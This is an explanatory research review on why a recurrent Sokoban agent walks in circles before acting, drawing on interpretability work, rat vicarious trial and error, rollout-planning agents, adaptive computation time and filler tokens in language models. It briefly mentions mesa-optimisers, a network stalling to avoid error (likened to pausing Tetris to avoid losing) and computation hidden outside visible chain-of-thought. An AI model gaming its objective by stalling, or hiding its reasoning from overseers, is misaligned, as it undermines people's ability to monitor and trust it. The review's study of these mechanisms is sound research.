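These labels explain the erasure results. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The agent relies heavily on work from earlier steps and stores most of it as routes, which is a much more specific description than "complex features".

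### How a route grows

The network builds routes with *kernels*, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. One group of kernels responds to the picture by activating a few squares of the path channels around each box and each target. These activations are the first segments of possible routes, and they point away from boxes and towards targets.

A second group of kernels extends the segments. If a "box right" channel is active on one square, the kernel activates the next square to the right, where the box would be after the push. Other kernels work backwards from the target. Kernels for turns pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, but their weights are smaller, so a route tends to go straight until something blocks it.

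Taufeeque and colleagues trace this in a level where a box can reach its target by two equally good routes, down and then right, or right and then down. By the second tick, both routes have started to appear, and "down" and "right" are about equally active on the box's square. The segments then grow from both ends and turn the corners. On the sixth tick, "down" wins on the box's square because its channel reinforces itself slightly more. The routes keep growing until the eighth tick.

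Each step has three ticks, so in ordinary play the agent would have to make its first move after the third tick, before the network had settled on which way to push the box. The agent would make its second move just as the network settled on a direction, with part of the route still unfinished.

A longer route takes more ticks to join up because each kernel reaches only one square in any direction. If the route grows by r squares per tick from each end, a route of n squares joins up after about n / (2r) ticks. The team reports that routes grow 7 to 10 squares from each end within "four steps" on a 20×20 board, but the map they cite for this comes from the fourth tick, so they probably mean four ticks. That would make r about 2. A 14-square route would then join up after three or four ticks, and a 28-square route after seven.

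Growth alone can therefore explain a wait of one or two steps on the training boards, where few routes for a single box are that long. It can't easily explain why the agent's success rate keeps rising as the number of thinking steps increases to six.

### Dead ends and competing routes

Some of the remaining time probably goes into correcting routes that fail. Walls put negative values into the path channels. The same kernels that extend a route also carry these negative values back along it, which weakens the route square by square until another can replace it.

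In one 20×20 level, a route growing backwards from the target went straight on at a junction, because the straight kernels are stronger. It turned at one wall and ran into another. The negative value from the second wall travelled back and weakened the choice to go straight at the junction, so the route grew along the other branch. According to the conference slides by Taufeeque and colleagues, the route had reached the wall by step 5 and the correct route was in place by step 9. A single dead end can take several steps to correct, though probably fewer on a board of normal size.

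To test this explanation, the team made the values at the wall positive, and the network then planned a route through the wall. They repeated the edit in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had lost more than half its activation next to a negative square. The edit prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. The team thinks the second figure is lower because negative values in the short-term channels have other causes, including competition between routes.

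In that competition, each direction's short-term channel reinforces itself and inhibits the others on the same square, so a small lead grows until one direction remains. The long-term channels don't compete this way, so the network can store a push for later.

The competing directions reinforced themselves and inhibited each other after 19 million steps of play, less than 1% of training. This fits the finding that thinking steps were already useful by 70 million steps.

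The team also looked for these mechanisms in four more DRC(3,3) networks, trained separately. An automatic method found 28 to 36 channels for box and player movements in each, compared with 38 in the original. All four had the kernels that extend routes, and most showed the competition clearly. The team did not check for pruning in these networks, so the evidence that negative values correct dead ends still comes from one network.

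The mechanism also explains why more time sometimes doesn't help. Taufeeque and colleagues built zigzag levels of increasing size, and the agent failed every level that was 16×16 or larger, however many thinking steps it had. On large boards, the activations fade as a route gets longer, so the route never connects. When the team multiplied the hidden-state update kernels by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25×25. This result would be hard to explain if the extra steps only extracted general features of the board.

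However, the researchers acknowledge that they can't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. This is a serious gap, because the order of the boxes often determines whether a level becomes locked. In the case study where six thinking steps let the agent solve a level it had otherwise failed, it succeeded by pushing box A before box C. The known mechanism could explain how the network developed a route for each box during those steps, but not how it chose a better order.

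They also found that moving the player by one square sometimes changes which plan the network chooses for no apparent reason. A few circles might therefore help just by disturbing a bad plan, although thinking steps in which the picture stays fixed replace most circles.

### Whether this is search

The network does more than extract features, but researchers disagree about whether it searches. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network doesn't do this.

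One reason was the weak relation between the thinking steps a level requires and the number of positions A* examines. Another came from a probe for the network's estimate of future reward. Given the whole board, the probe predicted the estimate almost perfectly. The team also read the estimate square by square, looking for different values for competing plans, but did not find them. They also did not find several plans represented at once.

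Bush and colleagues used a broader definition of planning and reached a different conclusion about their own DRC(3,3). They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. In one of their examples, the network first extended the obvious route for a box, then abandoned it as impassable and formed a longer one. They liken the method to a search that runs forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, extending many segments at once. Their evidence for evaluation was mostly maps of examples like this one, which show that a route changed but not why.

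In the later work on path channels, editing the negative values at a wall stops the correction, so those values are a cause of it. The work also shows that two routes for the same box can be active at once, which weakens one of the earlier reasons for doubt.

The network chooses between routes by how soon each is complete and how active it is at that point, not by comparing their total value. Taufeeque and colleagues started it with a 13-square route and a 7-square route already drawn in its hidden state. It chose the longer route when both were two squares short of completion, but the shorter one when the longer had three squares left and the shorter had two.

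This does not rule out search. Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm, extends all routes at the same pace and stops when the first one reaches the goal. It finds a shortest route without scoring any of them. The Sokoban network does something similar for each box, but less reliably. It generates partial routes, rejects some that fail and selects one. Nobody has shown that it compares complete solutions to a level, including the order in which the boxes are pushed.

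The distinction matters to the researchers because they set out to study *mesa-optimisers*, trained systems that pursue goals through their own reasoning, and in the paper on path channels they say they found one. The computation account doesn't depend on it, because routes take time to grow and correct, so an agent can benefit from waiting whether or not the process counts as search.

### Spreading the computation over several steps

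If a recurrent network continues its calculation from one step to the next, it should need fewer layers within each step. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents built from the same type of layer as the DRC. The agents ran through their layers once per step. Some kept their hidden state between steps, and others reset it at every step. The researchers varied the number of layers and made shallower networks wider to keep the total computation per step roughly constant.

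They trained the agents for 50 million steps and tested them on 1,000 unfiltered levels. These are the solve rates for the largest networks:

| Layers per step | Hidden state kept | Hidden state reset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.2% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 98.7% | 78.5% |
| 8 | 95.7% | 92.0% |
| 16 | 88.6% | 93.0% |

The agent with memory did almost as well with two layers per step as with four, and more layers made it worse. Without memory, performance improved up to 16 layers. Anokhin and colleagues found the same pattern with a simpler type of layer, where the two versions differed by only one connection.

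Planning may not account for the whole gap between the columns. Every agent took its top-ranked move during the test, and the shallow agents without memory probably got stuck in endless loops more often.

Probes gave more direct evidence. At the start of a game, a four-layer agent's hidden state predicted more of the player's future moves than a two-layer agent's did, but the two-layer agent caught up within a few steps. A one-layer agent also gained on an eight-layer agent but never quite caught up. Anokhin and colleagues cautiously write that these results are consistent with the shallower agents continuing their computation over several steps.

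This supports the idea that later steps can finish earlier calculations, but it doesn't show that an agent must idle to benefit. Anokhin and colleagues give the example of an agent that refines its plan while walking through a corridor. They didn't study idle moves, but counting them would be worthwhile because the two-layer and four-layer agents solve almost the same share of levels. If an unfinished plan causes waiting, the two-layer agent should pace more at the start.

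### What makes the agent wait

An agent that can plan on the way to a box needs some further reason to walk in a circle. There are at least three possibilities:

- *Self-monitoring*: the network represents the fact that it is waiting, and stops when it judges its plan to be ready.
- *A weak-plan signal*: the network doesn't represent waiting, but something in it tracks how weak the plan is and holds back pushes in the meantime.
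- *Default movement*: nothing holds the agent back. It has to move at every step, and while no route has won, its moves lead nowhere in particular.

In their conference slides, Taufeeque and colleagues describe the agent as "waiting for the eureka moment when it thinks it can solve the level". Taken literally, this describes self-monitoring. The only direct test of that idea is their cycle probe, which had an F1 score of 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering "yes".

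The lower figure shows how rare cycles were in the data. Always answering "yes" gives perfect recall and a precision equal to the share of steps in cycles, p, so the F1 score is 2p / (1 + p). A score of 12.8% means p was about 6.8%. If the trained probe's precision and recall were both 31%, its "yes" answers would have been right between four and five times as often as random guesses. The hidden state therefore contains some information about cycles, but the probe could not identify them reliably.

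A probe's weak performance is only modest evidence that the signal is absent. The network might represent waiting in a form that a linear probe can't read, or only in the first five steps, which weren't in the data. The probe also had thousands of inputs but relatively few examples of cycles to learn from.

The label is also a problem because a step counts as part of a cycle only if the agent later returns to the same position. Predicting the label perfectly on the first step of a cycle would require the network to represent that the agent will return. An agent could represent "not ready yet" without representing that it will return.

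A high score would not have been conclusive either, because the probe might have detected something that tends to accompany cycles, such as a locked level or a weak plan. To show that a signal controls waiting, researchers would have to edit it and see whether the agent starts or stops pacing. The existing result does not support self-monitoring, but it provides little evidence about whether the agent has a weak-plan signal, which nobody seems to have probed for.

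Default movement needs no such signal and is plausible given the known mechanism. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the network copies box routes into the player's channels, which also compute a path from the player to the box. Other channels pick out the direction at the player's own square, and the last layers turn it into a move. Every action available to the original agent is a step in some direction, so even when the routes are still weak or evenly matched, one direction will be slightly stronger and the agent will take it. A tick or two later, another direction may be stronger.

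This might also explain why the agent usually avoids pushing boxes while it paces. The player's own routes stop at boxes, so a push seems to require a route for the box. Without a box route, the agent can wander fairly safely. This is an inference from the wiring, and nobody has tested it on actual cycles.

Three earlier results fit default movement well. The first is that plans improve little during a circle, which would be odd if the agent were waiting for a complete plan. An agent that moves off as soon as one route wins only needs to have settled the next push.

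Another is the agent's haste on the trap levels of Bush and colleagues, where a bad route had probably already won. The third is that the agent circles on locked levels until time runs out, as it would if no route could connect a box to a target. (For this reason, Taufeeque and colleagues excluded cycles after the last box placement from their NOOP experiment, which reduces the risk that lost games inflated those counts.)

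The agents trained with a NOOP complicate this account slightly. They often stood still instead of walking, so the wiring alone can't determine the default. Training must have made NOOP a likely output when no route had won. This is still compatible with default movement, but it brings the idea closer to a weak-plan signal, because the output layers must somehow respond to the lack of a clear route.

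Researchers could separate the two explanations by reading the path channels throughout a cycle. If the default-movement explanation is right, the leading directions should be almost equally strong when the cycle begins, and the cycle should end when one becomes clearly stronger. If there is a separate signal for weak plans, editing that signal should make the agent wait even when one route is clearly the strongest.

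They should also check whether the network tracks time. Taufeeque and colleagues, in their informal notes on the channels, describe one whose values on the outer walls rise steadily as the game goes on, and another that may track either time or expected reward. Either channel could cause a wait of fixed length. A simple test would be to hold the first channel constant and count the cycles.

### Whether "deliberate" is the right word

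Taufeeque and colleagues call most of the cycles "deliberate", consider a small share accidental, and describe the pacing as "purposeful". Their experiments support the word "deliberate" if it means only that the cycles don't happen by chance. If the cycles were random errors, thinking steps and NOOPs would not replace them so consistently.

But default movement passes the same tests. It has a regular cause, and thinking steps remove it by giving the agent time to settle on a route. A regular cause isn't enough to make behaviour deliberate, since hiccups have one too. In ordinary use, "deliberate" implies that the agent has some representation of what it is doing and does it for a reason. Self-monitoring would justify that description, but the team's own probe found no good evidence of it. A weak-plan signal would justify a more limited word, such as "controlled", because the agent would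 be waiting in response to the state of its plan.

"Purposeful" may require less. On one influential view in the philosophy of biology, a trait has a purpose if selection preserved it for one of its effects. The purpose of a heart is to pump blood, though hearts don't represent this. Taufeeque and colleagues seem to mean something similar when they write that training "incentivized" the pacing and that the purpose of the pacing is to give the network time. On this view, even default movement could be purposeful.

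Pacing's survival through training doesn't show that it has a purpose. Natural selection preserved the heart's thumping sound only because it comes with pumping, and pacing could be a by-product in the same way. Training rewarded a network that grows and corrects routes over several steps, and such a network may wander before it settles on one. To show that pacing has a purpose, researchers would need evidence that training kept it because the delay improved later moves.

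The competition between routes offers a way to look for this evidence. The team has already changed the network's behaviour on large boards by multiplying some of its weights. Other researchers could strengthen the inhibition between directions, so that one route wins sooner. If the agent then paced less but locked more levels, the slow choice would be useful, and training could have preserved it for that reason. If the agent paced less and solved as many levels as before, the wait would look more like a side effect. The change might also damage the network in other ways, so the fairest comparison would also test both versions with six thinking steps before the first move. If the changed agent did worse only because it chose too early, those steps should restore most of its lost performance.

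## Pauses in animals and in agents built to choose when to think

Researchers can more easily judge whether a pause is useful or a side effect when they can follow what happens during it. They can record a rat's brain while it hesitates, and the designers of some artificial agents built the pause themselves and know what it contains. We can use these cases to find out which outward signs accompany computation, then look for the same signs in the Sokoban agent.

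### Rats at a choice point

*A Robotic Approach to Understanding the Role and the Mechanism* describes how the psychologist Edward Tolman trained rats to choose between a black door, which led to a reward, and a white door, which led to an empty room. While learning, the rats moved their heads from one door to the other as if considering which to choose. They did this more often as they began to learn, and less often once their performance was stable. Tolman called the behaviour *vicarious trial and error* (VTE) because he thought the rats were trying out each option without going there.

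Nobody could check this in the 1930s, but later researchers could use *place cells*, neurons in the brain's hippocampus that fire mainly when the animal is in a particular place. By recording many of these cells while a rat runs around, researchers can learn where each one fires, then use the firing to estimate a position.

Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, did this with rats in mazes built from T-shaped junctions. As a rat made its decision, the estimated position moved ahead of the rat, first down one path and then down the other. It moved ahead of the rat more than behind it, so the rat was probably not just recalling how it got there. In his doctoral thesis, Johnson (2008) linked these forward sweeps to VTE and found that they depended on the task and the rat's experience.

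Rats sometimes pause and sometimes go straight on as if they had already decided, according to Redish (2016) in *Vicarious trial and error*, which also describes a shift from deliberation to habit. According to *The hippocampus and exploration*, Tolman divided learning into three phases. At first, the rat picks options at random and shows no vicarious trial and error (VTE). VTE then becomes frequent as the rat's choices improve, and it stops once they no longer improve.

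The pauses can also return when something unexpected happens. Hasz and Redish (2018), in *Corrigendum*, a correction to the summary of an earlier paper, describe a task in which rats made two successive choices. VTE at the first choice point became rarer as the rats repeated the same choice. At the second, it increased only after the maze had taken the rat somewhere unexpected.

### Other readings of the rat's pause

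A rat that turns its head also sees something new, so in Tolman's task it may just have been checking which door was black. *The hippocampus and exploration* also treats VTE as a search for information, but in memory rather than in the room, which explains the forward sweeps better than a glance at a door would. Still, seeing a path could help activate the cells for places along it.

The pause may also reflect uncertainty without helping to resolve it. Miles, in a doctoral thesis, describes VTE as an outward sign of "deliberation/indecision", and most of the dispute is about which of the two it shows. *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation*, a study of people in a virtual maze, found that they paused longer and turned further when an offer was only just worth taking. But they did the same when they accepted poor offers or turned down good ones,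 so a long pause did not guarantee a good choice.

In rats, the association is more favourable. *Flexible decision-making is related to strategy learning, vicarious trial and error* reports that rats were far more likely to choose correctly when they showed VTE. But this is only a correlation, and rats may both pause more and choose better when they are paying attention.

The sweeps are less specific to the pause than they first seemed. *Sampling motion trajectories during hippocampal theta sequences* found that the hippocampus constantly represents alternative paths as a rat moves around an open area, whether or not it faces a decision. In *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, researchers could predict a rat's choice from its brain activity in the shared corridor, before it reached the junction.

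Kay and colleagues found cells that switched rapidly between representing the rat's present path and a possible future one (Neuroscience News, *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths*). The switching grew stronger near the decision point but didn't appear to control the choice. So neither a forward sweep of neural activity nor an intention that can be read from it is enough to show that a rat is deliberating.

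Experimenters have to interfere with the process to settle the matter. Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012, *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*) destroyed the hippocampus in some rats and performed sham surgery on others. The damaged rats chose less accurately in a maze where the reward kept moving to a new place. The sham-surgery rats showed more vicarious trial and error (VTE) before they had located the reward than afterwards. This pattern fits uncertainty at least as well as planning, since a rat that doesn't know where the reward is has little to plan with.

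The damage was also permanent, so it would have affected the rat's memory of the maze as well as what happened at the junction. A more precise test would disrupt the sweeps only while the rat was pausing. Theories of VTE usually involve the prefrontal cortex as well as the hippocampus, but in *The ventral midline thalamus coordinates prefrontal–hippocampal neural synchrony* (2022), Stout, Hallock and colleagues wrote that no experiment had yet shown that VTE requires both.

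### An agent that can imagine a route

Experimenters can interfere with an artificial agent as precisely as they like. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) trained small recurrent networks to find a hidden reward in a 4×4 maze whose edges wrap round, so that an agent leaving on the right reappears on the left. Each time the agent reached the reward, it was placed on a random square and had to return. It had 20 seconds of simulated time to reach the reward as often as possible.

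At each point, the agent could move in one of four directions or perform a *rollout*, an imagined run through the maze that leaves its actual position unchanged. In a rollout, the network chooses up to eight moves using its own policy and predicts where they would lead using a learned model of the maze. The run ends early if it reaches the predicted location of the reward. For its next decision, the agent also receives the list of imagined moves and a signal for whether they reached the goal.

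For the maze agent, a real move took 400 milliseconds and a rollout took 120. There was no penalty for thinking and no discount on later rewards, so a rollout's only drawback was the time it took. It made up for that time if it saved an average of 0.3 moves. A Sokoban agent that idles for one step loses a whole move's worth of time, so idling has to save much more to be worthwhile. The Sokoban agent can also plan while it moves, but the maze agent can't perform a rollout while moving.

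Jensen and colleagues let their agent learn when to think. Over 8 million training episodes, it learned to use rollouts for about 30% of its decisions, mostly far from the goal and early in each run. It was more likely to perform another rollout if the last one had failed to reach the goal. Networks performed fewer rollouts as training went on, and smaller networks often performed more than larger ones. Hanna and Corrado analysed thought actions of this kind, and their theory predicts the decline with practice. The agent may have kept using rollouts because it trained on only 3% of the roughly 270 million possible mazes.

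The same team gave the task to 94 people. To estimate thinking time, they measured how quickly each person responded when the screen showed the best path, and allowed for this delay in the other episodes. Like the agent, people thought longest before the first move and when far from the goal.

The match was weak in finer detail. When Jensen and colleagues made the agent follow each person's route, its probability of starting a rollout correlated at 0.186 with the person's thinking time. Distance from the goal alone correlated more strongly with thinking time, at 0.272. With the effect of distance removed, the agent's correlation fell to 0.070, or about half a percent of the variation. Even this small correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, and noisy estimates of thinking time would have lowered all three figures. But most of the resemblance arises because people and agents both think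 longer about longer routes.

### What the imagined runs do

The evidence that rollouts help the agent is much stronger. Jensen and colleagues made the agent perform a fixed number of rollouts before it set off, and allowed no more after that. The more rollouts it performed, up to at least 15, the fewer moves it needed to reach the goal. When they banned rollouts, the agent collected fewer rewards. It also did worse when they moved the same number of rollouts to random moments, so the agent had been choosing useful times to think.

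They then compared rollouts that reached the goal with rollouts that didn't. For each maze, they generated rollouts from the same position and hidden state until they had one of each kind. A successful rollout made the agent more likely to take that rollout's first move, and a failed one made it less likely. Since everything else was identical, the content of the rollout must have caused the difference. Recordings of rats cannot establish this, because experimenters cannot return a rat's brain to an earlier state and change what the rat imagines.

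Jensen and colleagues ran a control that is particularly relevant to the Sokoban agent. They let their agent spend time on rollouts but removed the results from its input. The network still had the extra updates to its hidden state, but these alone helped far less. The Sokoban agent has only such updates. They can still improve its hidden state, because the plan grows there, but the success of rollouts shows only that pausing to plan can help, not that any pause will benefit a recurrent network.

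### Rats that had to wait anyway

Jensen and colleagues also looked for rollouts in existing recordings of three rats, which had to keep returning to a "home" location in a maze whose walls changed between sessions. The analysis used *replay*, which occurs mostly while an animal is standing still and consists of brief sequences in which place cells fire as if the animal were travelling along a path. Replay is distinct from the sweeps during VTE. Papale, Zielinski and colleagues (2016), in *Interplay between hippocampal sharp wave ripple events and vicarious trial and error*, found that the brief bursts of activity associated with replay were rarer at the reward site when VTE was more common.

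The first step of a replay matched the rat's next real move 62% of the time if the replay reached home without crossing a wall, and 40% of the time if it didn't. The difference was not significant when the rat was about to leave for an unknown location and could not have known which replays were successful. These results resemble the artificial agent's, but the rat might already have been inclined to go the right way, which would explain both the replay and the move.

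Other evidence points away from immediate planning. Gillespie, Frank and their colleagues found that replays rarely matched a rat's next move and more often showed places where it had recently received a reward (Simons Foundation, 2021). Frank suggests that replay updates a map that the animal may use later. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found signs of both uses in people. Replay of possible paths before a choice was stronger when planning was more useful, while replay after the result favoured paths that the person had visited less in the recent past.

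The length of the rats' pauses did not help decide between these readings. Unlike people, the rats did not pause longer when home was further away. Jensen and colleagues point out that the rats had to eat and then wait 5 to 15 seconds for the next reward, so they could have planned without losing any time. An animal can therefore be planning even if it does not pause longer on harder problems.

### Charging a network for extra steps

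The idea of letting a network choose how long to compute is older. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let a recurrent network update its hidden state several times before answering. After each update, it produces a number between 0 and 1, and it stops once these numbers add up to at least 0.99. If they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, for example, the network stops after the third update. Training then minimises:

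prediction error + τ × computation time

The parameter τ sets the penalty for each extra step. Graves writes that without a penalty, the network would ponder for as long as possible, because it can't make an error until it answers. Pausing a game of Tetris to avoid losing is the same kind of stalling.

With a suitable penalty on extra steps, the number of steps often rose with the amount of work required. In an addition task, it rose roughly in line with the number of digits. A network predicting Wikipedia text one character at a time took more steps at spaces and punctuation, but no more than usual on random identification numbers. Those numbers are very hard to predict, and more computation can't help.

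The rule had exceptions. In a task with chains of logical operations, some networks took more than ten steps on a single operation, the easiest case, and fewer on chains of moderate length. Graves suspects that these networks had learned different methods for short and long chains.

Extra steps can also help even when the network does not choose when to take them. Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018), in *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, replaced the adaptive rule with a fixed number of repeats for every input. The resulting networks solved both the addition task and another of Graves's tasks, and the best fixed settings needed less training than the best adaptive ones. Three repeats were enough for addition, whereas the adaptive networks that solved it averaged at least five. Success with imposed thinking steps therefore doesn't show that the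 Sokoban agent waits when it needs to.

### Which signs to look for in Sokoban

| Sign | Where it goes with known computation | How it could arise without useful computation | In the Sokoban agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer pauses on harder problems | Addition networks, and rollouts far from the goal | Close options prolong indecision, and hard levels produce more lost games | Nobody seems to have published cycle counts by difficulty |
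| Fewer pauses with practice | Rollouts during training | Noise and uncertainty also decline | Nobody seems to have published counts across training |
| Hidden content predicts the next choice | Rollouts that reach the goal | An intention may already be present before the pause | Yes, but also outside cycles |
| Better choices after more time | Forced rollouts | Attention or easy cases can produce the correlation, unless experimenters control the time | Yes for imposed thinking steps, untested for the agent's own cycles |
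| Changing the content changes the choice | Matched successful and failed rollouts | Unlikely | Yes in ordinary play, untested during cycles |
| Moving the pauses makes play worse | Rollouts at random moments | A fixed habit of waiting at the start could produce it | Untested |

Longer pauses on harder problems are the most often mentioned sign of thinking, but among the weakest. Graves's identification numbers suggest a better test, which is whether pauses are longer where extra computation helps. For Sokoban, researchers could sort levels by how much six thinking steps improve the result, then see whether the agent paces more at the start of the levels that benefit. They would have to block the agent's own pacing while sorting, because otherwise a level on which it already paced for long enough would seem not to benefit from extra time.

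The history of VTE also suggests looking for a rise before any decline with practice. Tolman's rats did not hesitate at first, when they chose at random. If the Sokoban agent circles to plan, circles that lead to progress should become common only after extra time has become useful, which happened within the first 70 million steps of training. Circling from noise should be most common at the start. Wavering would be harder to rule out because it should also appear later, once the agent has developed competing routes to waver between.

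The random-timing comparison that was informative in the maze needs adjusting for Sokoban. A pause after a bad push often comes too late there, so even an agent that always waited for four steps at the start would beat one that waited at random moments. Experimenters could instead keep the waits at the start but swap their lengths between levels. They could record how long one of the agents with a NOOP stands still before its first push, then give each level the wait that the agent chose on another and block any further idling, which would keep the total waiting time the same. If the agent then solved fewer levels, it had been fitting its waits to the levels. If it solved just as many, the waits might still have been useful, but only as a fixed habit like the repeats in the experiment by Fojo and colleagues.

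## Idle tokens and waiting in language models

A language model writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Some tokens contribute nothing obvious to its answer, such as a row of dots, a count from 1 to 100, or a "Wait" in the middle of a calculation. Agents built on language models may also do nothing for several seconds between actions. Researchers have run controls on idle tokens that nobody seems to have run on the Sokoban agent's cycles. But the results may not apply directly to that agent, because an extra token does not give a language model what an extra step gives a recurrent network.

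### More layers or more places to work

Most language models are *transformers*, which pass every token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the calculation for one token can use what the layer below produced for that token and for all earlier ones. Researchers call reading from earlier tokens *attention*. Results move up the stack and forward through the text, but never from a higher layer to a lower one.

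Suppose each of a hundred boxes contains a slip with the number of another box. A network has to start at box 3, follow twenty slips and name the last box. Each of its layers can follow one slip. A recurrent network with three layers per step can follow three slips per step, so it finishes during the seventh step. Every idle step adds three more layers to the same chain of calculation.

A transformer with three layers can follow only three slips from box to box before it answers. Adding a hundred dots after the question gives the network a hundred more places to calculate, but the longest chain of calculation is still three layers, because the first layer at the last dot can't use what the third layer worked out at an earlier dot. The extra places allow some shortcuts, such as working out where two slips lead from every box at once, but the network still can't follow a long enough chain of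 slips.

Tokens that the model chooses can add depth. If the transformer writes down the number of the third box, that number enters the first layer at the next position, and the network can follow three more slips from there. It finishes on its seventh pass, like the recurrent network. This is partly why written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, helps language models. But a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can pass on only log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits, at most, and a dot that the model was certain to write passes on no information.

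Fixed dots can still help with problems that split into independent parts. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, used a puzzle called 3SUM, which asks whether any three entries in a list add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. One of their examples has four entries:

A = 01, B = 10, C = 73, D = 27

Four entries form six pairs, so six dots can each add up one pair. The dot for B and C gets 83, which needs 27 to make 00. At each dot, the next layer searches the list for the entry that completes the sum, which for B and C is D. No dot depends on another's result, so six dots need no more layers than one. A list of 12 entries would need 66 dots but the same number of layers.

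Pfau and colleagues also describe the limit formally. Without written reasoning, a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, roughly those that fixed-depth circuits can solve. Adding filler tokens doesn't change this, even if their number grows polynomially with the length of the input. With a long enough chain of thought, a transformer can solve problems outside TC⁰.

"Buying time" therefore describes an idle step in the DRC better than it describes a row of dots. The dots give the model more room to compute in parallel, which helps only if it can divide up the work.

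### Filler tokens before 2025

Researchers first tried filler tokens to find out why written reasoning helps. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether the extra tokens help regardless of their content. They replaced the model's reasoning with groups of three dots and varied the length in steps of five tokens, from zero up to the length of the longest of 100 sampled chains of thought. The dots brought no general improvement. Pfau and colleagues report the same result for the commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 on ordinary question-answering and maths tests.

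Also in 2023, Goyal and colleagues gave models a special pause token, which *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes as a way to provide "thinking time". Pause tokens improved results on a range of tests if they were present from the start of training. Adding them only later in training gave mixed results, according to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026).

In their 3SUM experiments, Pfau and colleagues showed that ordinary dots can work as filler too. They trained a small transformer with four layers and 34 million parameters. With filler, it solved every 3SUM problem in the main test. Without filler, it did much worse, even after five times as many training steps. The gap grew as they lengthened the list to 12 entries. On an easier matching task with disguised inputs, the model with filler reached 94% accuracy.

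The small transformer needed special training to use the dots. Its training data mixed examples containing dots with examples that listed every sum of two entries, work that can be divided among the dots. When the written examples adapted their steps to each problem, so that later steps depended on earlier ones, the model did not learn to use the dots. Steps in human reasoning usually depend on earlier ones in this way, which may be why the commercial models of 2023 had not learned the skill from ordinary text.

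### Recent models without special training

By the end of 2025, some large models benefited from filler without being trained to use it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested recent models that had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. Brauer and colleagues report that in his tests, a count of 300 numbers used as filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require three linked facts. Greenblatt also found that repeating the question could help.

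Repeating the prompt may help for a reason unrelated to extra time. A transformer processes each token using only that token and the ones before it. If a multiple-choice prompt lists the answers before the question, the model processes the answers without any information about the question. When the prompt is repeated, the model can use the question from the first copy as it processes the answers in the second.

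*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested the effect of repeating the prompt on seven models in February and March 2025. Repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark, and made none significantly worse. The gains were larger when the answer options came before the question. As a control, the researchers padded the prompt with full stops to the same length. This brought no improvement, so the gains in these tests came from the content of the second copy rather than the added length.

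In July 2026, two teams published broader tests of filler with no useful content. Brauer and colleagues placed dots, numbers or letters of the alphabet between the question and the answer, after five worked examples with the same kind of filler. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models with a count from 1 to 100, after ten worked examples. Within each condition, the filler was the same for every problem, so it could not give away an answer. These are some of their results:

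| Model | Task | Without filler | With filler | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | Chain of simple equations | 31.1% | 61.0% | Brauer and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | Chain of simple equations | 18.4% | 36.4% | Brauer and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3 | Recall a fact and add a number | 54% | 72% | Brauer and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nested arithmetic | 45.8% | 57.0% | Baherwani and colleagues |
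| Claude Opus 4.5 | Four-digit multiplication | 71.8% | 81.8% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| Qwen3-235B | Four-digit multiplication | 69.6% | 69.2% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | Four-digit multiplication | 33.2% | 30.9% | Baherwani and colleagues |

Several models do benefit, but the gains vary widely. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on the arithmetic task, the most of any model, but the experimenters could not insert the filler themselves through its interface, so selection effects may have inflated the figure. GLM-5 did not benefit significantly on either task.

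An average gain can also hide losses, as it did with the Sokoban agent's thinking steps. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall two facts and add them, counting as filler corrected 135 of 1,500 answers (9%), but accuracy rose by only about three points. The filler must have turned roughly 6% of the answers from right to wrong.

Those 1,500 problems make up the whole test, including the ones the model first got right. More filler helped up to a point, then stopped helping or did harm.

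The choice of filler also affects performance, although none of it is relevant to the question. In Brauer and colleagues' experiments, scrambled numbers and letters helped DeepSeek V3 less than ordered ones. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B. Several kinds lowered its multiplication score when the prompt had no worked examples but gave the best results when it had ten examples, and some that had helped became harmful. The score of a larger related model, Qwen3.5-397B, fell to almost 0% after lists of animals or colours, mostly because it produced long outputs instead of short answers.

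Similar differences appear on multiple-choice questions. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 percentage points from adding characters such as spaces and full stops, mainly in smaller models. Adding more than 64 copies of a special padding token severely reduced the performance of every model except one. If filler only provided extra room for computation, the choice of filler should matter much less.

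### Does the model work on the question in the dots?

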